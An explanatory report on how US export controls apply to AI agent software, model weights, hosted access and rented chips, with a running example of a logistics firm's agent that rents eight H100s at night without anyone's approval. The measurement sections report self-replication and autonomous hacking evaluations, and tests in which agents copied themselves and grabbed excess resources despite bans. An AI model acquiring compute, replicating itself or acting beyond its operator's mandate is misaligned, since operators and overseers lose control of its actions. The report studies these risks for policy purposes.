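# Export and licensing controls on general-purpose AI agents and the computing power they buy

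## What export controls regulate, and where an AI agent meets them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or showing them to certain foreigners at home. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and fast computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Permission takes the form of a license, but an item does not need one just because it is dual-use.

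An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little human direction between steps. Export law was not written with agents in mind. Much of the EAR dates from 1996, and the exclusions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the rules' scope, still include phonograph records and children's painting books. The law's typical case is a person who sends a crate, a disk or a set of drawings to another country. An agent's parts, however, often come from different companies, some of them never leave the provider's building, and the agent may buy more computing power by itself.

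Governments impose these controls partly for military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It tightened the rules in December 2024 to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapon systems and artificial intelligence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Cyber operations are a newer worry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 directive, which restricted foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The directive reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits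 them.

Export controls are also meant to limit who can run a capable system at all, since anyone who holds a copy of a model file or rents a chip abroad can use it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), links the November 2026 rule to concern that foreign adversaries were running their work on chips in third countries, some of it through rented cloud servers.

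### The steps of a US export analysis

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which contains ten general prohibitions, a person may go ahead without a license unless a provision of the EAR requires one. The Bureau's *Part 732* lists steps an exporter can follow to find out whether a license is required. They begin with three questions: "What is it? Where is it going? Who will receive it?" The exporter also needs to know what the recipient will do with the item and what else the recipient does.

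The first question is whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. They apply mainly to items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines as commodities, software and technology. Software means programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, including in blueprints, formulas, manuals or conversation. A commodity is any other article, material or supply. The definition does not include services, so a company that exports a server to a customer has supplied a commodity, while one that keeps the server and lets the customer run calculations on it appears to have supplied no item.

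An item falls under the EAR if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product also falls under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than a certain share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. The foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with US technology, or in a plant that is itself a product of US technology. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so these rules matter a good deal for computing power.

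Published software and technology are outside the EAR, although BIS still controls some published encryption software. Software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for instance on an open website. US persons working with published software still have one prohibition to check, General Prohibition Seven, which bars them from supporting certain foreign weapons programs and military-intelligence bodies without a license. It is one of the few provisions in the EAR that mention services, and it also extends to items the EAR do not otherwise cover.

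There must also be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If a US company ships a server from Texas to Singapore, that is an export. If the Singaporean buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then passes it to a different user in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server stays where it is. Electronic transmission also counts, so a download from a US website to a computer in Singapore is an export.

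When someone in the United States releases technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person there, BIS treats the release as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person look at something counts as a release if it reveals the technology or source code. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine executes, so letting a foreign engineer run a compiled program is not in itself a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose.

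The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not count it as an export when a company sends or stores unclassified software abroad, provided the company uses end-to-end encryption of the required standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt the software, and does not deliberately store it in Country Group D:5. That group is the list of arms-embargoed countries in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But under Part 734 of the EAR, a person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the software, needs the same authorization as for the software itself. A license key that lets a customer use a program has the same export classification as the program.

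Classification means finding the entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the item. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, or 5 for telecommunications and information security. Its letter gives the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software, or E for technology. An ECCN that begins with 4D therefore covers software in the computers category. Anything under the EAR that no entry describes goes into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters classify items themselves, though they have a right to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification. Misclassifying an item does not excuse exporting it without a required license.

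Each entry also gives reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. For most entries, the exporter checks these reasons against the destination on a grid called the Commerce Country Chart, where an X means that the export needs a license unless an exception applies. A few entries state their destinations directly. The same chip can therefore need a license for one country but not for another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change how it reviews applications without changing which exports need a license. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

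Even when the chart shows no license requirement, end-use controls may require a license because of what an item will be used for or who will use it, whatever the item's classification. For example, an EAR99 program exported to a friendly country can need a license if the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, or if the program will be used in a missile project.

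Many end-use controls depend on the exporter's knowledge, which legally includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them, for example by taking care not to ask who the customer is. Knowledge also matters after the sale. Under General Prohibition Ten, a person who knows that an item was exported in violation of the rules may not finance, use, store or service it.

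BIS can also remove the uncertainty by sending a company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that it needs a license for specified transactions. The requirement applies only to the recipient. The June 2026 directive was an is-informed letter, as Mayer Brown explains. For foreign-made items, BIS officials may give the notice orally, but they must follow up in writing within two working days.

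License exceptions, which come last, are standing permissions for exports that would otherwise need a license. They apply mostly to requirements that arise from the control list and the country chart. They generally don't help when the obstacle is a forbidden end use or an order that denies someone export privileges.

### Four layers of an agent product

Export controls apply to one item and one transaction at a time, but an agent product is a bundle of items. For export purposes, it has four layers, and a different company may supply each one.

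The agent framework is the software around the model. It holds the instructions and credentials, connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and runs the loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next. A software company usually supplies the framework, which usually contains no model weights. Exporting it means sending a copy of a program across the border, followed by updates and perhaps a license key. This layer most resembles the software exports of the 1990s, and the EAR already have terms for it.

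Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. The supplier is the AI company that trained the model. Weights are stored as a very large file, which crosses a border when a customer abroad downloads it or when the company copies it to a foreign data center to serve customers there. In many agent products, the weights never reach the customer. "Software" and "technology" are both slightly awkward categories for weights, because they do not run on their own like an ordinary program and nobody reads them like a blueprint.

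Hosted model access is the use of a model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider may be the model's developer or a cloud company that serves it under contract. The framework sends a request, which may contain the task, the documents and the results of earlier steps, and the provider's servers send back text, code or an instruction to use a tool. An agent may repeat this exchange hundreds of times in one job. Requests and answers cross the border, but the weights, which are the valuable part, do not. The definition of an item leaves out services, and that omission matters most for this kind of access.

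A customer usually needs either a model's weights or hosted access to it. A firm can download an openly published model and run it on its own machines without a hosting provider, or pay for hosted access without receiving the weights. Firms often choose based on price and convenience, but the choice changes which export question their lawyers have to answer.

Rented compute is computing power, here mainly that of advanced AI chips, that a customer leases from a cloud company. Renting servers, storage and networking over the internet is known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The chips cross a border once, when the manufacturer or a server company ships them to the data center, perhaps a year before a given customer signs up. The rental moves only data and commands. Even an exporter who fills in every form correctly at the time of shipment can hardly name all the people who will later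 use the chips, let alone the programs that will place orders on their behalf.

### A running example

A US company sells a closed-source agent framework as a download. The buyer can run the program but can't read its source code and has no right to pass copies on. The framework calls a model that an AI company hosts in the United States. The buyer, a logistics firm in Singapore, uses the agent to plan shipping routes and has given it a budget and a cloud account. One night, the agent rents eight Nvidia H100s, which are advanced AI chips, in a data center in Malaysia to get more computing power for its planning job. No one at the firm approves the order or knows about it until morning.

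The framework clearly went from the United States to Singapore, but its classification is uncertain. It may fall under an entry on the Commerce Control List, or it may be EAR99. It is also unclear whether it matters that the framework encrypts its traffic, as nearly all networked software does, or that a customer could use it to probe other people's computers as well as to book containers.

The weights have stayed in the United States throughout. If the AI company opened a data center in Singapore to serve customers there faster, it would have to send a copy of the weights there, and the questions about classification and destination would apply to that copy. Would the answers be the same for a model whose developer had already posted its weights publicly on the internet?

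With the hosted model, the logistics firm receives thousands of answers but none of the model's code. Has the AI company exported anything to Singapore? If so, did it export once, when it opened the account, or with every request? If access to a model counts as a release, the nationality of each employee who types a request could also matter, even for employees in a California office.

Someone exported the eight chips to Malaysia before the agent existed, with or without a license, and identified an end user, either to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or only for the exporter's own purposes. Part 772 of the BIS rules defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. That could be the data center, which owns the chips, or the logistics firm, which uses them for an evening. If it is the logistics firm, each new tenant might amount to an in-country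 transfer, and a cloud company takes on new tenants throughout the day. Eight chips is also a very small order by industry standards. A rule could sensibly ignore orders of that size, at the risk that a thousand agents might each place one.

The EAR impose duties on "you", which the glossary defines as any person, firm, government, labor union, fraternal organization or other association, a list that does not include software. When a rule depends on knowledge, the candidates for having that knowledge are therefore the firm that set the agent's budget, the company that wrote its framework, and the cloud company that took the order, though none of them chose these chips. Foreign law also matters. Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules makes explicit that complying with the EAR excuses nobody from foreign law, and Singapore and Malaysia both have their own export control statutes.

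In a variant of the example, the logistics firm has a parent company in China. The software, the model, the office in Singapore and the eight chips in Malaysia are all unchanged. But China is in Country Group D:5, and under the November 2026 rule, whether chips for a foreign data center need a license can depend on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Does the cloud company have to find out who owns a customer if it has dealt only with that customer's software, which pays by credit card?

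## How AI agents obtain computing power

An AI agent has no legal identity or bank account, so to rent computing power it needs something that a person or company has given it, such as an access key, a payment card or a funded digital wallet. The logistics firm's agent in Singapore could have rented its eight H100s in several ways. These differ in how much the cloud company would know about its customer and in when, if ever, a human would have approved that specific order.

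### The operator's cloud account

The most direct way for an agent to obtain computing power is through a cloud account that belongs to its operator, the person or firm that runs it. The operator opens the account, accepts the terms and supplies billing details. It then creates access keys, strings of characters that show which account a request comes from, and stores them where the agent can use them. To start a server, the agent sends a request with a key. The cloud company checks that the key has permission to start that kind of server, starts it and bills the operator.

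On 6 May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a connector that lets coding agents call any AWS programming interface through a single tool (AWS 2026). These presumably include the interfaces for renting servers with advanced chips. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The operator sets the agent's permissions, and AWS logs what the agent does. According to AWS's description of the wider toolkit, agents need an AWS account and credentials to make these calls. AWS therefore sees the operator as its customer, much as it would if an employee had typed the same commands.

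The human approval comes in advance and in general terms, when the firm decides what the key can do. A cautious firm could withhold permission to rent expensive machines, or to rent anything outside Singapore. AWS also lets the firm write standing instructions for the agent, for example about which region's data centers to use. These are weaker than permissions, which AWS enforces whatever the agent does, because they work only if the agent follows them.

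### Payment credentials

An operator can also give its agent a means of payment that many sellers accept. The payment company Stripe offers one through its digital wallet, Link. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent requests approval to spend a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves, and Link returns a payment credential that works once. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, customers can review requests on the web or in a phone app, and the agent never gets the underlying card or bank details. Meta's personal agent, Muse, also uses Link, and Stripe reports that Muse asks consumers to approve every purchase.

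With these agent payments, a human approves each order, or at least its price and seller. The seller receives a valid payment but may not know who will use the goods. Stripe offers the payments only to customers in the United States and Canada, though sellers can be elsewhere. The firm in Singapore could not use them, but a Canadian firm's agent could in principle pay a data center in Malaysia.

Other products set a budget instead of requiring approval for each purchase. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview on 7 May in which a developer connects a wallet from Stripe or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and sets a spending limit for each session. The agent then pays without stopping for approval, and AWS's infrastructure enforces the limit. Coinbase launched its own wallets for agents in February. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) lists spending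 caps for each session and transaction, along with automatic screening that blocks high-risk payments. It also names computing power as something an agent could buy.

Many of these payments use x402, an open protocol named after the web status code for "payment required". When an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with that code and a price. The agent then signs a payment in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the US dollar, and sends the request again. According to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, the process requires no login or subscription. A seller that asks for nothing more may therefore see only a payment from a wallet address. The wallet company may know who funded the wallet, but the protocol does not require the seller to find out.

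Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* says that agents cannot easily sign up for services because they lack a stable identifier. This also makes it hard for sellers with a legal duty to know their customers to identify who is buying. A spending limit does little to help, since it caps how much the agent can spend but not necessarily what it can buy. Unless the operator adds further restrictions, an agent given $500 for data subscriptions could spend it on chips instead.

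### Services that open accounts for agents

An agent with a payment method may still lack an account with the company it wants to buy from. On 30 April 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) introduced a way for agents to open one, designed with Stripe. The user first signs in to Stripe and asks the agent to build something. The agent chooses the services it needs from a catalog. Stripe then vouches for the user's identity. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials for the agent, and Stripe supplies a token that Cloudflare can charge. The agent can buy a domain name and put a working website online in the same session.

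Cloudflare relies on Stripe for the user's name, and has invited any other platform with signed-in users to fill the same role. A provider that relies on such a platform to identify a customer knows that customer only as well as the platform does. This matters for the know-your-customer checks that some compute providers must make.

The user approves the arrangement by signing in, supplying a payment method and accepting Cloudflare's terms, which Cloudflare says a human must do. The rest of the process needs no human steps. Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend with any one provider. Users can set their own limits, overall or for a single provider, and Stripe notes that a limit can block a new service from starting. Stripe's command reference also describes a non-interactive mode, in which a command option records that the user accepts a provider's terms.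 The provider can't easily tell whether a person read those terms.

In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna, Stripe's product lead for the service, later reported 49 participating providers. Stripe's examples of their services include databases, web hosting and access to AI models. An agent can rent the chips themselves through a marketplace.

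### Marketplaces and resellers

A chip-rental marketplace lists machines from many owners and handles orders and payments. The research firm Sacra describes Vast.ai as the largest, with more than 17,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips such as the H100) from 350 hosts. A competitor, io.net, claims in a press release carried in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* to have more than 10,000 GPUs in over 130 countries.

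The documentation for io.net's *Agent Cloud* describes how an agent rents computing power. The user creates a key in an io.net account and gives it to the agent. The agent browses the hardware, gets a price estimate and starts a machine, and can later extend or end the rental. One listed machine has eight H100 chips and is in Canada. The agent must specify a location with each order, so it also chooses the country where the chips are, unless its operator has already done so. That choice may depend on price alone, though it can affect which export rules apply.

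If the account runs short of credit, io.net replies with an x402 payment request. An agent with a funded wallet can pay it in USDC and try again without human help. The only human approval is creating the key and funding the wallet, perhaps weeks earlier.

Sources disagree about how much io.net knows about its customers. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a company blog post, describes agents as able to use the service without identity checks. But io.net's instructions start with a key from a user's account, so io.net can at least link each order to an account. That does not show how much it knows about the person who opened the account. The machine's owner may know even less if the marketplace deals with the customer on the owner's behalf.

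Resellers create a similar gap. A reseller rents capacity from a large cloud company and rents it out again, often with its own software on top. The cloud company's customer is the reseller, so if an agent buys from the reseller, the cloud company may have no record of the agent or its operator.

Some GPU rental companies also accept ordinary payment methods. According to a customer story published by Stripe, Runpod takes cards, bank debits and Link, and its users start their workloads in under a minute. Stripe has opened the Link wallet to agents, so an agent might be able to rent GPUs from Runpod with a single approved request.

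### What has been measured

All these products depend on an operator setting the agent up to buy things. Researchers have also tested how far models can get through the necessary steps by themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations cover skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other machines. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

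The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and keeping the copy running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent. The top models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. These results come from two years of government-led testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

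The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and the institute warns that a model that passes them might still fail in a real setting. At the time, it considered models unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in the real world, because they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to do so. These are good reasons not to read the 60 percent as a forecast of runaway AI systems, but they are less reassuring about ordinary purchases, because an agent with its operator's account and budget does not have to hide from anyone, and someone else has already passed the identity check.

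Newer tests suggest that the later steps have become easier too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of themselves there. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, and from 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4. The models broke into these machines rather than renting them, so the scores are not directly comparable with RepliBench's results on buying computing power. But a model that can set itself up on a hacked machine could probably do the same on a rented one.

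There is less evidence about what agents buy in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connectors increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute counted listings and did not check whether the connectors worked as described. Coinbase reported more than 50 million x402 transactions by February 2026, and The Defiant later cited a company figure of more than 160 million. Neither total separates computing power from other purchases. At Stripe, agents send 70 percent of the command-line requests for its programming resources, according to Banna, but most such requests need not involve a purchase.

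### Ordered, unforeseen and forbidden purchases

When an agent rents chips, its operator may have asked for them, may have given the agent a broad task without thinking of chips, or may have told it not to rent any. These cases differ in what the operator knew, and therefore in who is responsible for the order.

In an ordered purchase, the operator tells the agent to get computing power. Companies already sell this as an everyday service. In one of io.net's sample instructions, the operator asks an agent to find the cheapest cluster of four H100 chips and run a program on it. The operator has chosen the type and number of chips but may have left the agent to choose the seller and the country.

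An unforeseen purchase is one that an agent's broad mandate allows but nobody expected. The logistics firm's agent made one when it rented chips to plan shipping routes. Cloudflare and Stripe designed their service to give agents this sort of freedom. The agent picks services based on the user's request and preferences, and the user doesn't need to know which services exist.

Both companies also recognize that the results may surprise the user. Cloudflare raises the possibility that an agent will buy dozens of domains, and Banna presents spending limits as a way to keep an agent from spending the whole budget with one provider. So there is good evidence that agents in ordinary use choose services their operators have not named. However, the companies describe a design and its risks, not a particular case in which an operator was unexpectedly billed for advanced chips.

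A forbidden purchase is one made against the operator's instructions. The evidence comes from tests of slightly different behavior. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers gave agents tasks on a computer cluster and measured how often they copied themselves and took too many resources. At least one model copied itself in every run of a standard test. In one variation, the researchers explicitly forbade the agents to consume the cluster's resources, although this conflicted with other parts of the task. The ban generally reduced these behaviors, and one model stopped copying itself altogether, but the effect depended heavily on the model.

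Those agents took resources they could already access, without paying for them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during security evaluations, but those incidents did not involve purchases either. A firm that wants to prevent forbidden purchases should probably not rely on instructions alone. A spending limit enforced by the payment company or cloud provider is a stronger safeguard, though an agent could still make a forbidden purchase that costs less than the limit.

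### What eight H100s cost and what they can run

Renting eight chips for a day (192 chip-hours) costs between about $230 and $1,180 at the prices quoted by Sacra and BlockEden.xyz. These figures are rough because Sacra's comparison is undated and rental prices change quickly. They also exclude charges for storage and data transfer.

| Supplier | Price per H100 per hour | Eight H100s for a day | How long $100 lasts | Source |
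|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Akash, a marketplace | $1.20–$1.80 | $230–$346 | 7–10 hours | BlockEden.xyz |
| Vast.ai, a marketplace | $1.74 | $334 | 7 hours | Sacra |
| Lambda, with an annual reservation | $2.40 | $461 | 5 hours | Sacra |
| AWS, lowest quoted price | $4.50 | $864 | 3 hours | BlockEden.xyz |
| A specialist in large clusters | $6.16 | $1,183 | 2 hours | Sacra |

Lambda's price requires a one-year commitment, so an agent renting chips for one night can't get it. Vast.ai's price is a spot rate for whatever capacity is available at the time. Even at the highest price, many firms would approve a night's rental without much discussion.

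Memory largely determines how big a model the chips can run. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so eight have 640. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. At 8 bits they take up 1 gigabyte, and at 4 bits half a gigabyte, usually with some loss of quality. If a fifth of the memory is set aside for the model's working data, eight H100s can run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) of roughly 250 billion parameters at 16 bits, 500 billion at 8 bits, or a trillion at 4 bits.

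Many useful models are far smaller. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the 2026 self-replication tests, has about 27 billion parameters and takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It fits on a single H100, so the logistics firm's agent could run eight copies on the eight chips it rented. Eight chips are far too few to train a leading model from scratch in any reasonable time, but they are enough to run a capable one without a hosting company. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month would end such a rental within about ten hours, even at the lowest price in the table. A $1,000 limit would cover the whole night at any of the listed prices.

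## How US rules classify agent software

The agent framework in the running example crossed the border as a copy of a program, so its vendor has to classify it unless it falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Control List entries that might apply cover encryption, hacking tools and software tied to advanced chips. None of them mentions agents, and most depend on what the developer built the software to do, whereas an agent's user decides much of what it does later by typing a prompt.

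### Published frameworks

Many agent frameworks are open source, which means the developer posts the source code online and lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Most of these count as published and are therefore outside the EAR. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines published software as software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

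Publicly available software is usually outside the EAR, whatever it can do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), this applies even to tools for breaking into computers. An open-source hacking agent can therefore generally go to a customer in China without a license, while a closed product with the same functions may need one. The distinction makes some practical sense, since a license requirement would do little to stop someone who can download the code for free.

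Section 734.7 makes exceptions for firearms and encryption. Files that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, stay under the EAR even when someone posts them online. Published encryption software also stays under the EAR unless its source code is public and the developer has met any notice requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* describes the notice as an email. A 2021 amendment limited the notice requirement to source code with non-standard cryptography, so developers of a framework that uses ordinary web encryption don't normally have to send a notice.

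A closed product does not count as published just because it contains open-source parts. The same Bureau of Industry and Security guidance treats a program with encryption that incorporates or calls public code as a new item, which its maker must evaluate as a whole. This affects vendors that build commercial agents on open-source frameworks. Code that people can read is also not legally published if its license forbids them to pass it on.

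### Encryption

The framework in the running example is closed, and the buyer may not pass on copies, so it is not published. The most likely reason for it to be on the control list is that it encrypts its traffic. ECCN 5D002 covers software that uses strong encryption to keep data confidential. Section 742.15 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules requires a license to export such software anywhere except Canada, unless an exception applies. Sellers of ordinary software rarely need to apply for a license, for reasons that go back to a dispute in the 1990s.

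The US government treated encryption software as a munition until an executive order of November 1996, cited in *Encryption Simplification* (2008) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved it to the Commerce Control List. At the time, security agencies wanted to be able to read foreign communications, and software companies wanted to sell the same products abroad as at home. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, introduced a new system in *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*. The bureau would review products before sale, collect reports afterwards, and watch sales of strong encryption to foreign governments more closely.

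In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) further relaxed controls on compiled programs whose source code was public, provided the programs were free of charge. In June 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) allowed exports of mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations after a 30-day review. The government kept encryption on the control list but stopped trying to license every program that contained it. Today the rules mostly depend on the product's purpose, how the vendor sells it and who buys it.

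The rules take account of a product's purpose by looking at its primary function. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) added a note that released products from encryption controls if encryption only supported some other primary function. BIS's *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 5* (2012) shows that the note did not cover products whose primary function was information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information. BIS has since rewritten the note as part of the encryption entry for hardware, which the software entry follows, but it kept the primary function test.

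An agent framework is hard to fit into this test. The logistics firm uses it to plan shipping routes, and a vendor selling a program only for that purpose would have a good argument for release. But this vendor sells a general product that mostly sends requests to a model, receives answers and processes information, which is close to what the encryption entry covers. A cautious vendor would probably assume that its framework is an encryption item and look for an exemption that is easier to qualify for.

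Vendors usually avoid the national-security and encryption controls through the mass-market rule, which covers products that anyone can buy through ordinary retail channels, including online, and install without much help from the supplier. The user must also be unable to change the encryption easily. A vendor can generally self-classify a qualifying product as 5D992.c and report this to BIS. Only anti-terrorism controls then remain, and these don't require a license for exports to Singapore or China.

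If the vendor then gives the program away, it may fall outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a free smartphone app, which is no longer subject to the EAR once the developer has classified it correctly and made it available. Whether the EAR covers an agent framework could therefore depend on whether the vendor charges for it.

The mass-market rule may not apply to agents sold only through negotiated contracts with custom work for each client. Their vendors can still use License Exception ENC, a standing permission to export encryption products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* excludes Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include heavily embargoed countries such as Iran. For most other destinations, a vendor of standard encryption software can classify the product itself and ship it, though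 customized encryption products face tighter rules. A framework that only calls standard encryption can usually be exported to Singapore without a license under either rule.

### Hacking tools

ECCN 4D004 is the entry most relevant to what an agent might do. According to Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), it covers software "specially designed" or modified to create, deliver or control intrusion software. Intrusion software evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to extract or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The law firm Wiley gives a similar definition in *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*.

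The entry covers the tool that creates, delivers or directs attack code, but not the attack code itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security classifies an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, as EAR99. A researcher in Texas can therefore send an exploit to a software company in Germany so that it can fix the flaw. The entry does cover a commercial product that launches exploits and controls the machines they break into.

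The current wording followed a failed first attempt. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export control lists, agreed to control intrusion tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) then proposed an entry for software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, public comments showed significant concerns about the rule's scope. The comments led the United States to reopen the issue with its Wassenaar partners.

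The partners published a narrower text in December 2017. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "command and control" replaced broader language to focus the entry on tools people could use maliciously. The new text also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and excluded certain software for updates and upgrades. BIS put the revised control into US rules in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

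BIS paired the control with License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under the eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, a vendor can ship listed hacking tools to private customers in most countries without applying for a license. The exception does not cover Country Groups E:1 and E:2, and it generally excludes governments in Country Group D, which includes China. It also excludes most private customers in China, but vendors can still send intrusion tools to banks, insurers, medical institutions, subsidiaries of US companies, and companies that need the tools to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.

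Under ACE, "government" includes a port operator or airline if a government controls at least 25 percent of its voting shares. A vendor also can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow set of exports. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary sales to private companies in Singapore, but a vendor does need to know a lot about its customers.

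Most networked hacking tools also use encryption, and when they do, the encryption entry, 5D002, normally takes priority. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a penetration-testing product, which imitates an attack to find weaknesses, stays under 5D002 if it has working encryption covered by that entry. A product that launches or controls intrusion software falls under 4D004 if it has no such encryption or if the maker has securely disabled the encryption.

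Encryption can have the odd effect of making a network penetration tool easier to sell to a private company in China and harder to sell to a ministry in Singapore. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*, a vendor that has filed a classification request can send encrypted network penetration tools to private customers in most of the world, including China. But the bureau's *When a license is required* lists a license requirement for sales to government customers outside a group of mostly European and allied countries, which does not include Singapore.

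Until 2022, a vendor might also have used ENC to avoid the ban on unauthorized hacking. BIS then closed this potential loophole by adding the same end-use restriction to ENC (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*).

### Software tied to advanced chips

The control list also covers software specially designed to develop or produce advanced AI chips such as the H100 (ECCN 3A090) or computers that contain them (4A090). These software entries, parts of 3D001 and 4D090, don't cover a program merely because it runs on the chips.

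The framework in the running example therefore keeps its classification when it rents eight H100s. An agent built specifically to design AI chips could be classified differently, because designing a chip is part of developing it. The vendor would have to check whether the agent was specially designed for chips covered by 3A090 or for chip design in general.

Some entries also cover software for using hardware, but the hardware is less sensitive. According to Base, a website that republishes the control list, one entry covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use certain lower-level computers, and this software is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A general agent that runs on almost any server would probably not count as specially designed for these computers either.

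Hardware can affect an agent's classification if the vendor sells a complete machine. Base reproduces a part of ECCN 4A005, the hardware counterpart of 4D004, that covers intrusion equipment that also meets the performance thresholds of 4A090. This part could cover a hacking agent shipped on its own server of H100s, though the same agent would be classified differently as a download.

If no entry fits, the framework is classified as EAR99. For the logistics firm, EAR99 and 5D992.c differ little, because neither requires a license for Singapore on the basis of the list alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would not have changed this, since its new entry, 4E091, covered certain model weights, not the software around them.

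### What "specially designed" means

Several of these entries use the phrase "specially designed", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in Part 772. Software can meet the definition if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the functions in an entry, or if it was made for use in or with a listed product.

The definition then releases some software that it would otherwise cover, including general-purpose software that its developer did not intend for a particular product or type of product. The developer must support this claim with records from the time of development, such as design documents, marketing plans or contracts, so a vendor can't decide after a sale that its hacking tool was general-purpose.

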